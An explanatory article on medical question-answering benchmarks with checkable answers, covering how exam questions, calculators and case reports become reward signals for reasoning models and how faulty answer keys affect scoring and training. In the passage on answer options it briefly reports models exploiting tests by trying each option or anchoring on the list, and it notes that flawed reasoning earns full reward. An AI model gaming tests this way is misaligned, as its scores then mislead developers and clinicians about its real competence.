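# Medical question-answering benchmarks with checkable answers, and their use in training and scoring reasoning models

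## What a checkable medical question is and how it becomes a training signal

A medical question-answering benchmark is a set of medical questions with known answers. Researchers use it to measure how well a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, handles medical knowledge and reasoning. Most of the questions come from the exams that doctors sit for a licence or a training post. Many have one fixed reference answer, so a program or a second language model can mark a response right or wrong without a doctor reading it. These questions are called verifiable, and a dataset's reference answers make up its answer key. Since late 2024, developers have also trained models on verifiable medical questions by rewarding a model each time its answer agrees with the key.

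*MED-RLVR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a typical example. A 23-year-old woman who is 22 weeks pregnant has had burning on urination for a day, with no fever or tenderness over the kidneys. The test-taker must choose the best treatment from ampicillin, ceftriaxone, ciprofloxacin, doxycycline, nitrofurantoin or none of the above. The answer key gives E, nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic for bladder infections.

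On a benchmark, this question is a test item. The model replies with a letter, a program compares the letter with the answer key, and the model's score is the share of questions it gets right. A model that picks letters at random has a one-in-six chance of getting this question right.

A developer can also delete the options and ask which treatment is best. The reference answer is then "nitrofurantoin", and the model has to give a free-form answer. Marking takes more care because the model might write "Macrobid", a brand name for the same drug. The verifier is the program or model that decides whether a response matches the reference answer. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, built about 40,000 free-form questions from exam items and used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the verifier.

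Developers can use the same question and key to train a model. Zhang and colleagues gave a small model multiple-choice questions like this one and had a program compare the letter it chose with the key. When the letter was right, the training algorithm adjusted the model to make similar responses more likely. They did not show the model explanations of the answers, such as why nitrofurantoin is the better drug.

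### How a reasoning model learns from the check

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before answering. OpenAI's o1 made reasoning models prominent in 2024. In a good chain of thought about the pregnant patient, the model might write that the absence of fever and kidney tenderness suggests a bladder infection, that doctors generally avoid ciprofloxacin and doxycycline in pregnancy, and that ceftriaxone, an injection, is more treatment than a simple infection needs.

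Writing the steps down helps because each new token depends on all the text before it, so the model can build on its own partial results. How much it helps depends on the question. On the medical calculations in *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 got 20.8% right when it had to answer at once and 37.9% when it reasoned first. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) found that a chain of thought helped models a lot on their own benchmark, *MMLU-Pro*, but made them slightly worse on its predecessor, MMLU, where most questions test recall.

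There are two main ways to teach a model to reason like this. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses written by a person or a stronger model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which needs only questions and an answer key, the model writes its own responses and training reinforces the ones the verifier marks correct.

In each round of RLVR, a program draws a batch of questions from the training set, and the model writes a response to each. The model generates responses partly at random, so two attempts at the same question can differ. The verifier picks out the final answer in each response, compares it with the answer key and returns a reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make rewarded responses more probable and unrewarded ones less so. The updated model answers the next batch. Zhang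 and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model this way, going through the 10,178 training questions of one exam dataset ten times. They had not first trained it on worked examples of medical reasoning.

The check covers only the final answer. Zhang and colleagues also required the model to put its reasoning and answer in separate marked fields, but their program did not judge the reasoning. A chain of thought that reaches nitrofurantoin through a false claim about the kidneys gets the same reward as a sound one.

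RLVR also teaches a model little from questions it never gets right, because there are no correct answers to reinforce. The model therefore needs some ability at the start, and Zhang and colleagues observed that their base model could already reason to some degree before training. Chen and colleagues combined SFT with reinforcement learning. They used half of their 40,000 questions for SFT, with reasoning that GPT-4o had written and the verifier had accepted, and the other half for reinforcement learning.

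### The main datasets

Six datasets recur throughout this literature, and four of them consist of multiple-choice exam questions. The pregnancy question comes from MedQA. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) assembled that dataset from real and mock licensing exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan, and most later work uses the English part. *MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) gathered a much larger set from Indian postgraduate entrance exams and practice tests. An English MedQA question averages 117 tokens and usually describes a patient, while a MedMCQA question averages about 13 and often asks for a single fact.

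The other two exam sets came later and were designed to be harder. MMLU-Pro covers 14 subjects, including health, and gives most questions ten options instead of the usual four. Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025) built *MedXpertQA* in response to OpenAI's o1-preview scoring 96% on MedQA. They collected 37,543 questions, many from the board exams of 17 medical specialties, and discarded those that were easy for models or people. Language models then reworded the rest, to lower the chance that they matched text in a tested model's training data, and licensed physicians reviewed the result.

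*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) instead uses research papers whose titles are questions, such as whether statins before heart bypass surgery reduce atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) afterwards. The model reads the abstract without its conclusion and answers yes, no or maybe. For the statin paper, the correct answer is "yes", because atrial fibrillation occurred in 16% of patients on statins and 33% of the others. The answer key records one study's conclusion, so the benchmark would still count "yes" as correct if a larger trial later found the opposite.

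The answer to each MedCalc-Bench question is the result of a clinical calculator, a formula or points score that doctors apply to a patient's data. The model must recall the rule, find the right values in a patient note and do the arithmetic.

| Dataset | Source of the questions | Size | Answer format | Usual use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (English) | Real and mock US licensing exams | 10,178 training, 1,272 development, 1,273 test | One of four options; more in the original version | Training and testing |
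| MedMCQA | Indian postgraduate entrance exams and practice tests | 182,822 training, 4,183 development, 6,150 test | One of four options | Training and testing, often on the development set |
| PubMedQA | Titles and abstracts of research papers | 1,000 expert-labelled, of which 500 test | Yes, no or maybe | Mainly testing |
| MMLU-Pro, health part | An older exam benchmark, filtered and extended | 818 | One of up to ten options | Testing |
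| MedXpertQA | US licensing and specialty board exams, among others | 2,455 text, 2,005 with images | One of ten options (text) or five (images) | Testing |
| MedCalc-Bench | Patient notes paired with 55 calculators | 1,047 in the first release | A number, score or date | Testing, and training in later releases |

### Why the method began in mathematics and code

Mathematics and programming suit RLVR because checking an answer takes little compute and the result is hard to dispute. A program can compare a final number with the reference or run code against a set of tests. Lucky guesses are rare because a typical maths problem has so many possible answers. In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed with its model DeepSeek-R1 that training on such checks alone could get a base model to produce long reasoning.

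Multiple-choice medical questions are as easy to check as maths and code problems, but they have far fewer possible answers. With four options, a random guess has a one-in-four chance of earning the full reward, and training then reinforces whatever text came before it. Zhang and colleagues point to this difference and report a possible effect of it. Their model's reasoning stayed much shorter than is typical in maths and code, and they saw none of the self-checking that other groups had described there. They suspect that the exam questions demand less reasoning. The model's small size may also contribute.

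Chen and colleagues are more optimistic about the field as a whole, and argue that medicine is narrower than general conversation and easier to verify. That is fair for exam questions, where an examiner has already chosen a single answer. It is much less clear outside exams, where several features of medicine make answers harder to verify.

One difficulty in checking answers is that a disease, test or drug often has several correct names. In an example from Khandekar and colleagues, HbA1c and glycohemoglobin are the same blood measurement. A verifier that looks for the reference answer as an exact string will reject a correct response that uses the other name. For this reason, Chen and colleagues judged exact matching impractical in medicine and used a language model as the verifier instead.

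Treatment questions raise a deeper problem because more than one answer may be acceptable. Jin and colleagues define the MedQA task as choosing the most appropriate of the options given. In the exam question, nitrofurantoin is clearly the best of the five drugs listed, but doctors also treat bladder infections in pregnancy with cefalexin or fosfomycin, which are not listed. Without the list, nitrofurantoin is one of several reasonable choices, and a verifier that accepts only nitrofurantoin would mark the others wrong. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o remove questions whose answer might not be unique. This protects the reward from such errors, but it also skews the training set towards areas of medicine with little disagreement.

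Medical answers also go out of date. The official exam questions in MedMCQA reach back to 1991, and a treatment that was standard then may not be now. One calculator in MedCalc-Bench estimates kidney function with an equation that includes the patient's race. In 2021 a task force of the two main US kidney organisations recommended equations that leave race out, so a response that follows the newer advice can disagree with the answer key.

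A real case also lacks information that an exam question would supply. The examiner includes what they think is necessary and implies that it is enough. The pregnancy question does not mention drug allergies or a urine culture, which a doctor would want to know about, but a response requesting them would score nothing. PubMedQA allows for some uncertainty, as 11% of its expert-labelled answers are "maybe". Zuo and colleagues describe coping with uncertainty as a central part of clinical reasoning, but each question in their benchmark also has one correct option.

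Finally, medicine has no equivalent of a formal proof, which a computer can check line by line. A clinical argument weighs probabilities, side effects and a patient's circumstances, and Chen and colleagues note that its steps are often not clear enough to verify. They borrowed from mathematics the idea of checking only the final answer. A right answer can follow from bad reasoning in either field, but mathematicians can also check the reasoning formally.

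Clinical calculations are the medical questions most like math problems. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) makes the same distinction between calculators, which have explicit rules, and questions about medical knowledge. In one MedCalc-Bench item, the patient has a total cholesterol of 215, an HDL of 10 and triglycerides of 385. The formula for LDL cholesterol subtracts the HDL and a fifth of the triglycerides from the total, giving 128. GPT-4 set up the calculation correctly but wrote 142. The verifier accepts laboratory values within 5% of the reference, so it correctly rejects that answer.

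Even when answers can be checked reliably, it can be unclear what the score measures. In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) gave two models the calculator's specification along with the question, and accuracy rose from about 52% to between 81% and 85% without additional training. This suggests that much of the original difficulty was in remembering formulas.

### One key for testing and training

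Developers now use the same answer keys to score models and to train them. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) built a suite of 30 medical benchmarks and packaged eight of them, including MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and MedCalc-Bench, so that developers can also use them for reinforcement learning. In a trial run, they trained one small model on three datasets at once, with a different check for each: a calculation verifier, a comparison of option letters, and a language model that graded free-form diagnoses. *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* (2025) released a test of more than 700 calculation tasks together with a training environment. The best test results it reports come from a model trained in that environment.

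Developers keep the training and test questions apart. MedQA splits its questions at random, which can leave similar questions in both sets. Pal and colleagues split theirs by exam, because exams tend to repeat questions, and removed near-duplicates from the test and development sets. Chen and colleagues screened their training data for overlaps of 64 consecutive characters with the test data.

None of this fully separates training questions from test questions, because questions from one source share their examiners' habits, preferred treatments and some of their mistakes. A wrong reference answer in the test set lowers the score of a model that answers correctly. During training, it rewards the model for bad medicine, and if the same mistake is in both sets, learning it raises the test score. This could happen with MedCalc-Bench, whose reference answers are computed by code. Krohn-Grimberghe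 found and fixed more than 20 errors in its calculators, some of them in the formulas, and one faulty formula can produce wrong answers for every question that depends on it.

Testing on a dataset from another source is a partial remedy. Zhang and colleagues trained on MedQA and tested on both MedQA and the health part of MMLU-Pro. Their RLVR model and an SFT model trained on the same questions did about equally well on MedQA, but the RLVR model was ahead by about 8 percentage points on MMLU-Pro. That suggests it had learned something more general than the patterns of one exam. The comparison was not quite even, though, because the SFT model had learned to answer directly, without a chain of thought. Both tests were multiple choice, so the result is weak evidence of how either model would do without answer options.

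## Turning exam questions and case reports into questions with one answer

Deleting the options from a multiple-choice exam question can leave a question that makes no sense or has several right answers, so developers have to choose which questions to convert and how to reword them. Chen and colleagues published a detailed procedure for this in December 2024 and used it to train their model HuatuoGPT-o1. Other developers have built datasets with different steps or from other material, such as clinical calculators and published case reports.

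### The HuatuoGPT-o1 procedure

Chen and colleagues started with 192,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of MedQA and MedMCQA. About 95% of these came from MedMCQA, judging by the sizes of the two sets. They kept 40,000 questions after filtering, but don't report how many each filter removed.

One question that survived describes a 51-year-old man with two months of fatigue and worsening breathlessness on exertion. His heart is enlarged and pumps weakly, and his ECG shows an irregular rhythm without P waves, the small waves that normally precede each heartbeat. The question asks for the most likely cause of his heart condition. The answer key gives chronic supraventricular tachycardia, a long-lasting fast rhythm that starts in the upper part of the heart. The procedure has five steps:

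1. Three small models (Gemma2-9B, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) attempted every question, and the researchers dropped the ones all three got right. At least one of the three must have got the tachycardia question wrong.
2. They dropped short questions, to keep those that need more reasoning. The tachycardia question includes an examination, an ECG, an X-ray and an ultrasound scan, so it stayed. Many one-line MedMCQA questions presumably did not.
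3. They dropped questions that ask for the incorrect option or have several correct ones. The tachycardia question asks for a single most likely cause.
4. GPT-4o read each remaining question with its options and correct answer, and labelled it "Pass", "Too Simple", "Ambiguous Answer" or "Not Reformulatable". The tachycardia question passed.
5. GPT-4o rewrote each question without options and wrote a short standard answer that a verifier could match precisely.

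The example also shows that these filters can miss a question with more than one reasonable answer. The answer key is medically sound, because a fast rhythm that lasts for weeks can weaken the heart. But heavy drinking can also cause an enlarged heart and this kind of rhythm, and the question mentions neither the man's drinking nor his heart rate. A model that suggests alcohol without having the list of options gets no credit for a reasonable guess. GPT-4o had both the options and the correct answer when it judged ambiguity, which may have made the answer look more clear-cut than it was.

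*Med-R³* (2025) prompts a model to check whether a question still has only one correct answer without the answer options. The prompt also rules out "least likely" questions and answers that are a range or a vague value.

NAVER's *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on the South Korean internet company's medical model, describes a lighter conversion. The developers deleted the options from MedQA questions, left the wording alone and used the text of the correct option as the answer key. A language model then checked only the questions flagged as possibly depending on the options or on a missing image. The developers kept questions when the result was uncertain. About 9,300 of the 10,178 training questions remained. Chen and colleagues kept a far smaller share, though they also removed easy questions. NAVER's lighter screening probably lets through more questions with several good answers.

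A model that rewords a whole case can lose or add a clinical detail. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of how a patient's sexual orientation or religion affects a model's answers, avoided this by having a model rewrite only the final question sentence. The study instructed the model not to hint at the answer or add new terminology.

### What the answer options are worth

Keeping the options allows exact checking with little compute, but it also rewards guessing. If a correct letter earns a reward of 1 and any other letter earns 0, a blind guess among *n* options earns 1/*n* on average.

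| Number of options | Average reward for a blind guess | Chance that at least one of eight guesses earns the reward | Share of rewarded answers that are luck, if the model knows half the answers and guesses the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 90% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 83% | 17% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 57% | 9% |

The third column matters because training often samples several responses to the same question. A model that guesses at random among four options will usually choose the correct one at least once in eight attempts, and training will reinforce that response.

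Models also rarely guess at random. A model that can rule out two of four options will guess correctly half the time, while one that can rule out two of ten will do so only one time in eight. The options can also help a model find the answer. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) cites earlier observations of models raising their scores by trying each option in the problem or anchoring their reasoning on the list.

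Models score much lower when the answer options are removed. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave 12 models 2,576 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets (a set of practice cases for the US licensing exam). Average accuracy was 82.3% with the options and 50.9% without them. Every model lost at least about 24 percentage points, and the two models trained specifically for medicine lost the most.

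Guessing explains only a small part of that drop. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest among four options, its score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A score of 82.3% corresponds to knowing 76.4%, so guessing accounts for about 6 of the 31 points. Some of the rest must come from questions where the model could recognise the answer or narrow down the options, but could not have produced the answer unaided. But Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the options from every question, including any that need them to make sense. So part of the drop comes from questions that no longer had one right answer, and the study does not show how large that part is.

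The drop in accuracy from hiding the answer options also depends on the questions. In *Green Shielding* (2026), hiding the options lowered accuracy by 22.2% on MedQA but only 3.9% on MedXpertQA. MedXpertQA's ten options may help models less than MedQA's four. Models also start from a lower score on MedXpertQA, so their accuracy has less room to fall.

Answer options may also hide weak reasoning. On the French benchmark *MediQAl*, models did worse on questions that need several steps of reasoning than on questions about facts. For reasoning models, the gap was about 2 points on multiple-choice questions and 7.3 points on open-ended ones. This is an argument for using free-form answers to train or measure reasoning, provided that the questions are still valid after conversion.

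Two changes make multiple-choice questions harder to guess. One is to add more wrong options, known as distractors, but these must be plausible, and each new one might turn out to be defensible as a correct answer. The other is to add "none of the above", so that the model cannot assume the right answer is listed. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) tested 28 models and found that they did worse when this was the correct choice, even when they had the relevant knowledge. Such questions partly test whether a model will reject every option. They are also useless for free-form training, because "none of the above" makes no sense as an answer without the list of options.

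NAVER trained one specialist model on MedQA questions without answer options and another on MedMCQA questions with them, then combined these and other specialists into a single model.

### Filtering by difficulty

Easy questions teach a capable model little and do not separate good models from better ones, so most recipes remove them. However, a question can look difficult because its answer key is wrong, in which case the filter counts a medically correct answer as a failure.

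Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have a wrong answer in the key. A filter that removes half of the sound questions and none of the faulty ones leaves 515, of which 5.8% are faulty, up from 3%. If it removes 90% of the sound questions, the faulty share rises to almost 24%. Real filters will do somewhat better, because models sometimes give the same wrong answer as the key, and the filter then removes those questions too.

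Shao, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Agents Bench for Complex Medical Reasoning*, applied a strict version of this filter. They kept 862 questions from eight datasets, choosing ones that fewer than half of the tested models answered correctly. GPT-4o scored 88.2% on the full MedQA set and 32.2% on its hard subset. Much of that drop results from selecting questions that most of the tested models got wrong.

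Four medical students in their clinical years rated how much reasoning 180 questions need, using a five-level scale. The hard questions more often reached the top two levels, which call for several linked steps, so the filter does select demanding questions. However, a question that needs a lot of reasoning can still have a wrong reference answer, and these ratings do not rule that out.

NAVER's developers had the starting model attempt each MedMCQA question ten times, then dropped the questions it got right every time or never. Dropping the questions it never got right should remove some with faulty answer keys, but also some very hard ones. Many questions the model could not really answer would still stay in, because a model that guessed evenly among four options would get at least one of ten attempts right 94% of the time.

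### Hard exam questions with clinician review

Zuo and colleagues used both people and models to select the questions for MedXpertQA. They had records of how examinees had answered most of the 37,543 questions they collected, and measured difficulty with the Brier score:

B = (1/*N*) Σ (*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ)²

Here *N* is the number of options, *ŷ*ᵢ is the share of examinees who chose option *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. If 70% choose the correct one of four options and 10% choose each of the others, the score is 0.03. If 40% choose correctly and 50% choose the same wrong option, the score rises to 0.15. Unlike accuracy, the score depends on how the wrong answers are spread across the options.

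The score is also sensitive to errors in the answer key. If 70% of examinees choose the correct option but the key lists one that only 10% chose, the score is 0.33, so the question looks harder than the genuinely difficult one. The model filter has the same bias, because it removed a question if any model got it right on every attempt and kept questions that every model got wrong.

Filtering by human answers left 10,146 questions, filtering by models left 4,737, and removing near-duplicates left 4,683. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then reworded the questions. In the text-only questions, they also replaced distractors that few examinees had chosen and increased the options to ten. Questions with images have only five options, because these often depend on what the image shows.

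Licensed physicians reviewed the results. In the 2,578 text questions, they found 399 with options that did not fit the question, 73 with inconsistent information and 56 with other faults. In the 2,105 image questions, they found 217 with inconsistent information, 100 with formatting errors, 70 with inconsistencies in the narrative and 53 that still contained details of their source. If no question had two faults, about one in five questions was faulty. The reviewers corrected most of these and deleted 223 questions, leaving 4,460.

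These figures show how many errors models can introduce when they rewrite questions, and why writing plausible distractors is hard to automate. They do not give an error rate for the original answer keys, because the published list covers only faults in the reworded questions and new options. Chen and colleagues also had a model rewrite their questions, but they describe no comparable physician review of the 40,000 questions in their set. The extra care in MedXpertQA took expert time, and the benchmark ended up much smaller. The MedXpertQA paper also asks developers not to train on it.

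### Numeric answers with a tolerance

Clinical calculation questions avoid the problems of guessing and synonyms, but the designer still has to decide how much numerical error to allow. In MedCalc-Bench, Khandekar and colleagues allow a 5% margin only when an equation gives a decimal result. Dates and points scores have to match exactly.

For the cholesterol question with a reference answer of 128, the verifier accepts answers from 121.6 to 134.4. A model that misreads the triglycerides as 358 instead of 385 gets 133.4, which is still accepted. A narrower range would exclude this answer but would also reject some correct calculations that round at an intermediate step.

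*MedPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical physics calculations, bases its range of accepted answers on its own questions. Its developers randomly changed each decimal input by up to 0.05%, measured how much the answer changed and added an allowance for rounding. They then chose the narrowest of five ranges, from 0.2% to 5%, that covered the result for almost all questions. They also calculated the answers that 97 specific mistakes would produce and counted how often the check rejected them. In one calculation, which calibrates the beam of a radiotherapy machine, the check never caught the omission of either of two correction factors. Such factors are usually close to 1, so omitting one breaks the protocol but barely changes the answer.

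*MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* keeps MedCalc-Bench's numeric answers but covers more of medicine, with 132 types of formula and 27 types of scale compared with 55 calculators. The approach still works only for medical judgements that already have a formula.

### Case reports with a confirmed diagnosis

Doctors publish case reports on real patients whose cases are unusual or instructive. A report usually gives the history, the test results and the final diagnosis, so a developer can hide the diagnosis and ask a model to name it without a list of options.

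In *MedCaseReasoning*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) built the largest early training set of this kind. They began with 98,994 open-access reports and kept the 28,313 that contained the word "differential", a sign that the doctors had discussed alternative diagnoses. OpenAI's o4-mini split each report into a case presentation, the doctors' reasoning and the final diagnosis, with instructions to end the presentation before the answer became obvious. The model also scored the reports, and the researchers dropped those with major gaps, fewer than two plausible alternatives or no stated diagnosis, which left 19,428. A check by a second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reduced the set to 14,489.

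Four physicians then reviewed 100 of the cases and judged that 92% of the diagnoses were faithful to the report and could reasonably be inferred from the presentation. In the remaining 8%, a model could reason well and still miss the reference answer. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that some presentations reveal the diagnosis.

The hardest choice in this design is where to cut the case report. If the developer includes the confirming biopsy, the model only has to read the result, but without it two diagnoses may fit equally well. NAVER found that some MedCaseReasoning presentations included the diagnosis or the confirming test. It had Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite all 13,092 training cases to remove them, and kept the original diagnoses as the answer key. It then checked the new versions with programs and had models review a sample. The checks looked for leaked answers and misquoted sources,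 which doesn't establish whether a physician would agree that each shortened case still supports only one diagnosis.

Other datasets change the selection or the format:

- *CUPCase* (2025) has 3,562 cases in two versions, one with three distractors and one that asks for a free-form diagnosis. Its creators checked the removal of the diagnosis by hand in samples of 35 cases.
- *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases* (2025) uses only reports published from July 2024 on, to limit contamination, and includes treatment decisions as well as diagnoses.
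- *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) keeps a report only if two models agree that it has a clearly defined diagnosis and reasoning that a reader can trace.
- *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) tests whether each report has enough evidence to support a diagnosis in stages. This and other structural checks cut 75,434 reports to 36,020. Incomplete stages of evidence ruled out 8,130 reports and a thin patient history another 6,378.

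Even with good filtering, case reports are a poor sample of ordinary medicine. Clinicians tend to write them about rare or complex diseases, and a model trained on them may diagnose such diseases too often. Exam questions are biased instead towards what examiners think every doctor should know.

### What the selection leaves out

Requiring a single answer excludes many treatment decisions, such as whether to operate or wait. *Beyond MedQA* (2025) notes that open-ended questions of this kind have no standard key, and *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) adds that a response may be partly correct, incomplete or wrong in a way that matters clinically. A dataset can include such questions by using the treatment in a case report as the key, but this key only records what one team did, and another treatment might have worked just as well.

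Requiring one answer also removes questions where the right reply is to ask for more information, and not only from exam datasets. Wu and colleagues note that their cases stop at a single point in time, whereas doctors revise a diagnosis as they see test results and responses to treatment. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) turns case reports into simulated oral exams, which are closer to practice, with clinicians screening and correcting each case. NAVER generated conversations in which the user leaves out relevant information, and trained its model to ask for it. It could not score those replies against an answer key, so it used rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for each conversation.

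The converted questions also leave out patients without a settled diagnosis. Wu and colleagues dropped reports that did not state a diagnosis, and the later case-report datasets have similar rules. But some patients recover before anyone finds the cause, and others live for years with symptoms that no test explains. A model trained only on the converted questions gets no examples of such patients, and the verifier marks it wrong whenever it replies that the information does not support a diagnosis.

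## Testing whether the answer key is right

A difficulty filter can keep a question because its reference answer is wrong. The mistake can't be found from the scores alone, so someone has to work through the questions again and compare the results with the key. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) at Stanford University did this for MedCalc-Bench, the benchmark of clinical calculations, in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*.

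There was reason to doubt MedCalc-Bench's answer key, because language models had helped produce it. Khandekar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to match patient notes to calculators and GPT-4 to extract the values each calculator needed. They then used their own scripts to calculate the reference answers from those values.

### The MedCalc-Bench audit

The audit had three phases: a cheap automated check, a fresh calculation of every answer, and a review by physicians of the worst disagreements.

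For the automated check, Ye and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each of the 1,047 test questions with its patient note, its reference answer and the values behind that answer. They let the model look up the calculator's rules on the web and told it to flag an answer only if the error mattered clinically. Because a model's output varies from run to run, they ran the check five times and counted an answer as a likely error only if at least four runs flagged it. They found likely errors in the answers to 279 questions (26.6%), spread over 40 of the 55 calculators. A physician looked at seven of these from his own specialty and agreed with the model each time.

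In the second phase, the researchers gave the same model only the note and the question, plus web search and a tool for running code, because seeing the old answer could bias it. The model could reply "unknown" if the note lacked something the calculation needed. The researchers again ran it five times and accepted an answer if four runs agreed, or if three agreed and a fourth came close. This gave a new key for 887 questions and left 160 undecided. The new answer differed from the old one by more than 5% in 220 cases and was "unknown" in another 66. Together, these cases make up 27.3% of the test set.

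In the third phase, three physicians on the team recalculated 50 of the questions where the two keys disagreed most. Each question was recalculated by one physician, in most cases without seeing either key's answer. The physicians accepted decimal answers within 5% of their own result and most points scores within one point. The new key agreed with the physicians on 37 of the 50 questions (74%), and the old key agreed on 10 (20%).

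Ye and colleagues conclude that at least 27% of the test answers are probably wrong or impossible to compute. They call this a minimum because the 160 undecided questions probably include more errors. However, a disagreement only shows that one of the two answers is wrong, and the physicians sided with the old key on a fifth of the questions they reviewed. At that rate, about 229 of the 286 disputed old answers would be wrong, or 22% of the test set. The close match between 26.6% and 27.3% is also weak support, because both figures come from Gemini, which could misread a scoring rule in both phases and in all five runs.

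The physicians did not recalculate answers on which the two keys agreed, so the audit does not measure how often both were wrong. Even with these doubts, an error rate of about a fifth is very high for a key that developers use for both scoring and training. In an earlier review cited by Ye and colleagues, clinicians recommended removing 10.3% of the test questions but accepted the remaining answers as valid.

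### What was wrong with the answers

Some errors arose when GPT-4 extracted the wrong value from a note. One question asks for the albumin-corrected anion gap, a measure of unexplained acid in the blood, of a 58-year-old man with diabetes. The formula subtracts chloride and bicarbonate from sodium, then adjusts for the blood protein albumin. The note gives no albumin level, and GPT-4 used the haemoglobin of 17.1 instead:

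(136 − 101 − 5) + 2.5 × (4 − 17.1) = −2.75

An albumin of 17.1 g/dL is impossible; a normal level is about 4. The man was severely ill, and his uncorrected anion gap of 30 is very high, but the old key turned it into a slightly negative number. The right response is to say that the note does not contain enough information. A verifier using the old key would reject that response and accept one that mistook haemoglobin for albumin.

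Other errors were in the scripts. The script for the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures how conscious a patient is, counted one component twice, which made the total too high. Krohn-Grimberghe corrected similar faults, each of which can affect an average of about 19 test questions.

In a third group, the question did not suit the patient. One asks for a 55-year-old woman's sodium level corrected for high blood sugar, but her blood sugar was dangerously low, at 33 mg/dL. The script applied the formula anyway, with correct arithmetic, and changed her sodium from 141 to 139.392. Ye and colleagues suggest keeping such questions and changing the reference answer to "unknown".

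The physicians' comments also pointed to questions with several defensible answers. Many notes cover weeks of a patient's care, and the question doesn't specify which day to score. The rules for calculating an answer can also change. For example, doctors compare opioid doses by converting them to an equivalent dose of morphine. Under older guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, they multiplied methadone doses above 60 mg a day by 12, but the current multiplier is 4.7. A methadone dose of 80 mg a day therefore converts to either 960 or 376 mg of morphine, and some US states still publish the older rule. Recalculating the answer can't settle which rule applies, so the question has to name the guideline.

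### Training on the old key and the new one

Ye and colleagues also measured how much the errors matter in training. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on the same 4,593 questions from the MedCalc-Bench training set. They rewarded one copy for matching the old key and the other for matching a new key from the audit's second phase. The prompt, question order and amount of computing were identical. Each copy wrote eight responses to every question, without tools, and could answer "unknown". A correct answer earned a reward of 0.9, and a readable format earned another 0.1.

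Both copies started at 28% accuracy on the 50 questions the physicians had answered. The table gives their accuracy late in training or afterwards. Ranges show results from two settings for how randomly the model picks its words.

| Test | Source of the reference answers | Trained on old key | Trained on new key | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 disputed questions | Physicians | 38.4% | 51.9% | 13.5 |
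| 887 test questions | New key | 62.6% | 71.4% | 8.7 (before rounding) |
| MedCalc-Bench v1.2 | The benchmark's own later revision | 62.9–63.0% | 63.1–64.1% | 0.2–1.1 |
| MedCalc-Bench-Verified | The benchmark's own later revision | 61.6–62.3% | 63.0–64.2% | 1.4–1.9 |
| MedQA | Exam key | 78.2% | 78.4–79.2% | 0.2–1.0 |

The copy trained on the new key did better on every test, and on the 887 questions it did better under each of nine combinations of training settings. The size of the benefit is much less certain.

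The 13.5-point gain was measured on 50 questions chosen because the two answer keys disagreed, which is where the choice of key should matter most. The gain amounts to about seven questions, and only one physician answered each question. The reported 95% interval, from 10.6 to 16.6 points, is narrow for such a small test, probably because it reflects variation between stages of training and not the chance involved in picking the questions.

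The test on 887 questions is larger, but its reference answers come almost entirely from the same Gemini procedure as the new training key. A model trained on that key can learn Gemini's habits as well as better medicine, and both raise its score on this test. For example, "unknown" is the new answer to 66 of the 887 questions (7.4%) but never appears in the old key. The copy trained on the old key therefore never earned a reward for that reply, which could explain much of the 8.7-point gap.

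The other three tests avoid this problem because their answers come from elsewhere. The gain across them averaged about 0.9 points, which is the most conservative estimate of what a better key adds. However, MedQA tests a different skill, and outside physicians have not fully checked the answer key for either revision of MedCalc-Bench. The experiment also used only one small model, and a larger one might respond differently.

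The training method probably explains why the harm was not greater, even though more than a quarter of the old key was in doubt. It compares the eight responses to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the reference answer is a wrong number that none of the responses contains, they all get the same score for their answers and the model learns almost nothing from the question. The harm comes when one response makes the same mistake as the key. For example, if both use the haemoglobin value as albumin and the other seven responses correctly reply "unknown", training reinforces the wrong response and discourages the seven correct ones. A wrong letter in a multiple-choice key may do more harm per question, because a model will choose that letter by chance much more often than it will produce a particular wrong number.

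### Faults in exam questions

Examiners write and review exam questions, so these probably have fewer wrong answers than MedCalc-Bench. But a question can lose its picture or answer options when it is added to a dataset, and an answer can go out of date.

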